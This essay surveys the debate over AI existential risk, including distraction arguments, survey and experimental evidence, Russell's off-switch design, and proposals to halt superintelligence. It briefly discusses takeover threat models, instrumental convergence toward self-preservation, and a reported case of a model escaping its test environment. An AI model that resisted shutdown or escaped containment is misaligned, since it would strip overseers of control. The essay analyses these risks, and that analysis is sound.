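1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and political leaders to aim their bills at future AI.
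2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The list of effects is a causal claim, so it is not enough to show that investment and extinction talk rose together. The step from those effects to distraction depends on whether attention and money for AI's dangers come out of a fixed budget, which is also an empirical question.

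Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four effects. (Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.) Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Google has addressed present harms too. In 2024 its chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

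Later events have undercut their answer about companies. The heads of three leading AI developers called for a slowdown within days of each other because of existential risk, so companies clearly do frame public discussion around future dangers, at least some of the time. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused the same three men of lobbying for "self-policing" to escape liability under existing laws. Whether the warnings also serve as advertising is a separate question about motive.

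Many critics also assume, beyond the two premises, that the extinction risk is close to zero. Bender and Hanna describe AI as overhyped and mostly useless. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that this would have been a fair description of AI in 2020. The review is right, because today's models do skilled work that the models of 2020 could not attempt. But the harms that Bender and Hanna describe don't depend on AI being weak, and a more capable system may do more damage to workers or in war. If the extinction risk is substantial, talking about it can still take time from other problems, but so does talking about any serious problem. Much of the disagreement over distraction is therefore about how large the risk is.

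### What happened when people read about extinction

Experiments can test part of this disagreement. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three, with 10,800 participants in total, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

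Each experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

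Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, its benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi suspected that this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

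The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P-value corrects for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
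| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
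| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised fear of existential risk by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In February, concern about immediate harms also rose, though it should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

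One result does favour the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This was the largest change in the table on either scale, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in June. Calculating from the published figures gives a plausible range for June from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. Hoes and Gilardi did not test British participants again. They report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

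In June, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments tested individuals who had just read five short items, so they do not show what months of such headlines would do. Participants could also give both kinds of danger a nine, whereas editors and legislatures have to choose between them because front-page space and sitting days are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar reservation. It discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms, and treats funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

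### Money, laws and public attention

If talk of extinction crowded out other concerns, groups that work on present harms should have found it harder to raise money after the spring of 2023, when extinction became a prominent topic. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the spring.

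Google search data give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In a simple statistical model of searches from January 2022 to late 2023, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, but a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most other topics, the link was too weak to tell from zero. The model assumes that general interest in AI was the only common cause of both kinds of search, which is doubtful. Searches are also only a rough guide to what newspapers printed.

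Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts resources and legislators' attention, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights in 2023, though introducing a bill takes little effort.

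The best evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms comes from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, and compare it to climate summits that discuss global warming and leave habitat loss to others. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee did not, however, rule out catastrophe.

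Lennard reports that opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as the executives issued their warnings. She finds the timing suspicious. But the opposition also suggests that years of extinction talk had not stopped people from organising against harms they could see.

Extinction talk may still have held back work on present harms. Interest in all AI issues grew after ChatGPT, and a group whose budget doubled might have tripled it without the doomsday headlines. But critics claim that attention was diverted, and so far they have better evidence of this at one summit than in budgets or laws.

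### Joining the two causes

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument, both as it applies to individuals' opinions and as it applies to the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks the people focused on extinction and those focused on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

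People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms can unite in objecting to the power of AI companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* argues from the left that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it ends in extinction, and asks why private firms should have such power over the future. A reader can accept this argument without deciding how likely extinction is.

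Another response is to treat present harms as a possible route to the larger disaster. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions until it can't recover from a shock. On the accumulative view, work against disinformation or surveillance also helps reduce existential risk. But this view does little to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a machine that could overpower even a healthy society.

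The two causes do sometimes compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning biased or abusive material out of training data, which could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about a takeover. There is also little goodwill between the two sides. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark among the speakers, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) presented it as a stage in his "descent into doomerism".

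They might agree more easily on particular rules than on why the rules matter. Gebru followed her question about the bridge by pointing out that builders need permits. A permit system for AI could require a company to prove that its test environment is sealed before running a model with the safeguards off. Someone who blames OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in would have reason to support that requirement, and so would someone who fears what a stronger model would do after a similar escape.

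## The researchers' case that studying the dangers is part of building AI

Stuart Russell has called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, according to the magazine Air Mail. When he and Tegmark answered ITIF in 2015, they relied mostly on the credentials of the people who were worried. In his other writing, Russell makes an engineering argument that does not depend on who makes it. He thinks keeping a machine under control is part of building it competently, so someone who studies how AI could go wrong is working on AI, not against it.

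### Containment

In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published *The Myth Of AI* on Edge, a website where scientists respond to each other's ideas. Lanier (2014) described the fear of superintelligence as a religion presented in technical terms that distracts people from practical dangers. He argued that if cheap drones start killing people, society has to control the drones whether teenagers or a computer program sent them.

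*Of myths and moonshine* (2014) was Russell's reply. The title comes from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, on which reactors and bombs depend. Russell used the story to show that a great expert's assurance that something is impossible can prove wrong overnight. He did not claim that it proved anything about AI. He thought a convincing argument that disaster was more than barely possible was enough reason to start work.

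Like Wiener, Russell worried about the objectives people give machines. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", because a machine told to maximise a few quantities will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about. AI researchers had spent decades making machines better at reaching an objective, and much less time on whether it was the right one. Russell wanted the field to aim for machines that pursue human values. He compared this to nuclear fusion research, which includes work on containing the reaction.

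By 2019, when he published *Human Compatible*, Russell had a design to offer. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains that the machine treats a command as evidence of what its owner wants, but can never be certain what that is. Suppose the owner asks for paperclips and the machine starts turning the family dog into them. If the owner lunges for the off switch, that is further evidence of what the owner wants, so the machine has a reason to let itself be switched off.

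A machine that is unsure of its plan can do better for its owner by letting the owner decide whether to stop it. Suppose the machine gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing the owner 10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. A machine that was certain of its plan would gain nothing by letting the owner decide.

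The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, which is harder when the machine is much cleverer than the owner. The machine also has to start with a range of guesses that includes the truth. In Russell's example, a robot learns that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when the truth is 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, it can't learn this from any amount of evidence. Russell admitted that nobody had a working system that solved this. His proposal is still good evidence against the Luddite charge, because it is a plan for a more useful machine.

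### "Against AI"

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, compared the fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. In 2016 he wrote in MIT Technology Review that few experts think AI threatens humanity. His evidence was a survey that asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive; 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", which he considered beyond the foreseeable horizon.

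Russell was one of the 67.5 per cent. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. By their reading, the headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked about danger, in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. (Only 29 of the 100 replied.)

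Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody accuses engineers who analyse nuclear meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said time would settle the rest of the disagreement. Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey, since a distant date does not imply a low probability of harm, but Bostrom's 29 replies were also weak evidence.

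Russell returned to the quality of the debate in a chapter of *Human Compatible*, which he adapted for IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He thought some of the arguments he had heard from well-known researchers were very poor. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He was more puzzled by a major report on the future of AI which stated, without argument, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. To Russell, this was as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that, out of tribalism, researchers had taken talk of risk as an attack on AI and united to defend it, even though this meant predicting that their own field would fail.

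Russell thought it bizarre to call anyone who mentions a risk "against AI", and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replied that nobody would build advanced AI without such benefits, so there would be no danger to discuss, and that there will be no benefits if the risks are not dealt with. He had a similar answer for Pinker, who trusts the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with AI. Russell pointed out that such a culture consists of people who look for possible failures and try to prevent them.

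Russell uses tribal language too. He classes his opponents' arguments as "denial" and titled one section of his book "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". In a 2021 paper, Yampolskiy collected dozens of insults aimed at people who worry about AI, including "luddite", "technophobic" and "fearmongers". In the same paper, he calls the most dismissive critics "AI Risk Deniers" and compares them to people who deny climate change. Calling someone a "denier", much like calling them a "Luddite", treats a disagreement as a fault of character.

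### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Russell uses the history of nuclear power to show that neglecting a technology's risks destroys its benefits. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several European countries abandoned nuclear power or planned to. From 1991 to 2010, the world added net nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

Techno-optimists such as Andreessen draw a different lesson from the same history. In his manifesto, he blames excessive caution for holding back civilian nuclear power, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Three Mile Island gives his view some support, because it did much to turn Americans against nuclear power even though it released little radiation and caused no known deaths. Both the accidents and the fear did damage, and the history does not show how much caution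 a new technology needs. It does support Russell's narrower claim that an industry has a selfish reason to prevent disasters.

The comparison with nuclear engineers shows that a person can study catastrophe and still want the technology to succeed. It is weaker as an argument about the size of the danger, and it does not settle whether AI could have anything like a meltdown. Reactor engineers know the physics of fission and can test a cooling system on a real plant. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, and researchers do not agree on a theory of how one would behave. Szilard had no reactor in 1933 either, but he soon had equations that other physicists could check.

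### Positions between "for" and "against"

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark sorted views on AI by when, if ever, people expect machines to surpass human intelligence and whether they think that will be good for humanity. "Digital utopians", such as Google co-founder Larry Page, expect it fairly soon and are almost sure it will be good. "Techno-sceptics", such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, think it is too far away to worry about; Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Neither group is worried, but their reasons contradict each other. Tegmark's own group, the "beneficial-AI movement", thinks the outcome is open and that safety research now can improve it.

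Tegmark called the last group, who are sure that the outcome will be bad and oppose AI, "Luddites". His classification is better than a single scale from optimism to pessimism, but it keeps the insult and applies it to other people. The label has also become awkward for him, because in 2025 his institute began collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be built safely and with public support.

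Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, was late to join the warnings about AI. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In July 2024 he answered common objections in an essay, "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously". He asks critics who say human-level AI is centuries away for evidence strong enough to bet the future on. He responds to the claim that companies will build only well-behaved AI by arguing that competition rewards cutting corners and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee good behaviour. He shares the hope for medical and scientific benefits, but thinks they are worth having only if people keep control of AI.

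Others compare the warning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason to believe in God. Bengio replies that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, but his reply is only as convincing as the estimates behind it.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 in an essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but made an exception for AI that could displace humans as the most capable minds on Earth. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. In a sequel in January 2025, he considered cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if the danger became acute. His preference for defensive technology is easier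 to apply to vaccines than to AI models, since a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, connected hope and fear more directly in "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay of October 2025. He recalled being a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when the light went on. With AI, he wrote, people have turned on the light and found real creatures, which they do not fully understand. Clark is optimistic that the technology will keep getting more powerful, and this is also why he is afraid. Russell made the same connection when he told a lecture audience that general AI would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last", as quoted in The Edge's *Will AI Be Humanity’s Last Act?*

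People who warn of extinction therefore often expect more of AI than the people who call them Luddites. Ng was calm in his Mars remark because he thought superhuman AI was far off. The warners' high expectations make it hard to accuse them of despising technology, but expose them to Bender and Hanna's charge that they believe the industry's advertising.

### Hopeful and worried at once

The essays come from a few prominent people, whose views might be unusual. In autumn 2023, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The team asked them to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100 per cent probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction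 as an example of the worst.

Among respondents, 68.3 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 58.6 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

Multiplying the first two figures shows that about 33 per cent of all respondents were optimists who saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something like extinction. In the whole sample, 57.8 per cent saw a chance that high. Most of these worried researchers, about 57 per cent, were therefore optimists who thought AI would probably turn out well.

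Support for safety work also didn't usually mean wanting to slow down. About 70 per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38.4 per cent chose faster, 34.7 per cent slower and 26.9 per cent the current speed. If the random groups who answered the two questions held similar views, at least a third favoured more safety research without favouring slower progress.

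Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with Russell's 2014 argument that a machine will do what people ask rather than what they want. Fifty-four per cent said it described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought the problem harder than others in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

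The exact percentages are less reliable. Grace and colleagues used different wording to ask randomly chosen groups about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent when they asked about AI advances in general, and 10 per cent when they asked about people being unable to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower after the graduates saw examples of very unlikely events.

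Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, so critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to answer. In her 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replied that the invitation had not mentioned risk, and that almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given the social effects of superhuman AI little or very little thought also put the risk of extinction or lasting disempowerment at a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also makes the 5 per cent less impressive as expert judgement, because many of the experts had barely considered the question. Grace claims only that the answers refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and says they should be treated as rough estimates.

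*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses the 2023 survey as its human benchmark. It asked 241 AI models the survey's extinction question. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement with people who are worried adds little evidence.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In the spring of 2026, 57.5 per cent of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a similar figure, 56 per cent, from a Pew survey of American AI experts.

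*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's next round, in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Half the experts therefore put the risk in the rapid case at 10 per cent or more. If the same experts answered both rounds, at least 7.5 per cent of them must have given such an estimate and also had a positive outlook, and the real share is probably larger.

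Ordinary users of AI have mixed feelings too. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 per cent of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent were worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent were both. The question was about risks in general, and most respondents probably were not thinking of extinction.

Experts who worry about AI differ on which risks concern them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent.

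### What divides the experts

If the extinction debate were between people who like technology and people who don't, the two sides should differ mainly in their values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When they paired opposing arguments by different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk had incompatible conclusions, compared with 37 per cent of the pairs on jobs.

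The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures along the way, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

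The method may miss some differences in values. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection rested on at least one unstated premise that the AI models had to supply, and speakers left out value judgements more often than any other kind of premise. Fridman's guests are also not a random sample of experts. Still, evidence about AI could in principle settle much of what divides them, which would not be true if they disagreed only about whether technology is good.

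Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a related division among 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, others as an agent that may resist. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Because 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, at least a fifth of the group must have held that opinion while also agreeing that researchers should be concerned.

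Field suspects that some scepticism comes from ignorance. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about the danger have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four texts to read. Respondents found an extract from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their opinions.

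### Credentials on both sides

Russell, Bengio and Hinton are as well qualified as anyone to speak about AI, but so is LeCun. Yampolskiy objects that most AI researchers are not experts in AI safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also points out that their salaries and reputations depend on AI's success. Both are reasonable reasons to be cautious about the sceptics. But safety researchers chose their field partly because they thought the danger was real, and their funding depends on other people thinking so.

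Forecasters with a good record of short-range predictions have tended to be less worried than specialists. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which such forecasters gave a median estimate of 1 per cent for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while experts on the various risks gave 6 per cent. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to say which to believe.

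Several of the best-known warners also run AI companies. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Altman once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody can plausibly call them Luddites, but a nuclear engineer who gave a new reactor a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation would be expected to refuse to start it. The usual defence is that somebody else will build the technology anyway, so careful people should build it first. Even if sound, that argument is about competition, and Russell's comparison with safety engineers does not support it.

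The comparison with safety engineers worked best when hardly anyone in the field wanted to stop. Russell ended his chapter with a joking quotation, which Slate Star Codex repeats, in which sceptics and believers both think a few bright people should start work on the problem but nobody should panic or ban AI research. They differ only in which half they say first. People who want a halt can't compare themselves to a plant's safety engineers, because they don't want AI development to continue.

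## The case for halting superintelligence, and for keeping the Luddite name

ITIF defines a Luddite as someone who seeks to hold back new technologies, and that fits halt advocates, at least on superintelligence. They can reply that they like technology, but they also have to explain why this one should be treated differently. Some critics of the AI industry embrace the name instead. They think the original Luddites were right to ask who controls a machine and who is worse off because of it, and many of them doubt the extinction argument.

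### Why halt advocates want a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that the halt would have to be imposed by law and apply everywhere.

Developers of modern AI write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the AI talks like a person, but they do not decide what the numbers do. As in the book, Yudkowsky argues that engineers will get only one try at controlling an AI stronger than humanity. Since nobody knows how capable AI can become before a mistake is fatal, he wants governments to halt development well short of that point. A ban in one country would not be enough, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in California.

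He therefore wants countries to gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A draft treaty from his institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid superintelligence and any work that "materially" advances towards it. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries that do not join.

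Yudkowsky sees little value in partial measures. He writes that closing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon in the air, but if the world shut down 5 per cent of AI research, everyone would still die, slightly later. His conclusion follows only if superintelligence is almost certain to be fatal. Someone who thinks safety work reduces the danger year by year, as in Bostrom's model of waiting, would value a short delay.

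Yudkowsky's comments on enforcement have caused the most trouble. In 2023 he wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The article came up at a White House press briefing and drew criticism within the movement. One reader, in a discussion headed *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, was alarmed to see a prominent member ask governments to commit in advance to strikes even on nuclear powers. Opponents shortened the proposal to "bombing datacenters", a phrase Yudkowsky says he never used. He also denies proposing nuclear strikes on datacenters. He did apologise for his wording in an old interview, after a reader quoted a passage in which he had imagined a treaty involving nuclear weapons.

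The engineer John Alioto called Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes violent rhetoric in a debate with Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Yudkowsky argues that in a well-run country the state's force is predictable and people can avoid it by obeying the law, unlike the force of a man with a bomb. The distinction is sound, but it does not make the policy safe. Yudkowsky's example is an illegal data centre in North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear bombs. He would destroy the data centre if diplomacy failed, and doubts that North Korea would retaliate. A government that put the risk from AI at 1 per cent could reasonably consider the airstrike the greater danger.

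He takes hope from nuclear treaties, which slowed the spread of the weapons without a world dictatorship. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived each failure to stop them. By his own argument, it would not survive one unauthorised superintelligence. If a ban had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year (an illustrative figure), it would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. Such a halt would give researchers time, and its value depends on how they use it. Commenters on his essay added that nuclear controls came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and that AI can make far more money than bombs.

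### How long, and how much AI

Halt advocates disagree about when a halt should end. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, would lift it once developers can build provably safe AI under democratic control. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute published in October 2025, requires broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely, along with strong public support. Its signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Stuart Russell. Russell described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, so he could sign it without giving up his comparison with nuclear engineers.

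Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a September 2026 bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

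Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as a line drawn against "one type of AI", but the bill's definition makes that line hard to find. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than far surpassing the best humans, and a prosecutor could argue that some of today's models already meet it. Developers facing up to 20 years in prison would need a clearer definition.

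PauseAI has a similar difficulty. Its FAQ promises that almost all existing AI would stay legal, but it uses GPT-4, a model from 2023, as its example of a system that poses no existential threat. The longer companies keep developing more powerful AI, the more systems that people already depend on will exceed whatever limit a government sets.

### Refusing one technology

In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They support nuclear energy, research to increase human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They think London was right to industrialise on coal, despite the lung cancer, because everyone ended up better off. They care about who bears the risk, and would let informed customers risk their own lives. Yudkowsky would leave decisions about products that harm bystanders, such as cigarettes, to cities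 and countries, but would require a treaty for products that can kill people on the other side of the planet.

PauseAI says most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists and that many work on AI. Its head of strategy, Matilda da Rui, told Shaastra that AI can help medicine and science and that the movement wants to stop only the most capable general-purpose systems until people can control them.

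The idea of giving up selected technologies reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use these technologies without the factories and rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy had spent his career building software and did not want to give up computers.

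Joy saw some merit in a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", about people becoming dependent on machines, even though Kaczynski had badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument".

Joy's precedent was the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, helped by the lack of inspections. Joy knew that relinquishment would need inspections on an unprecedented scale. Today's advocates of a halt have an advantage over him because large AI data centres, which use a great deal of power and depend on chips that few factories can make, are much harder to hide than germ laboratories.

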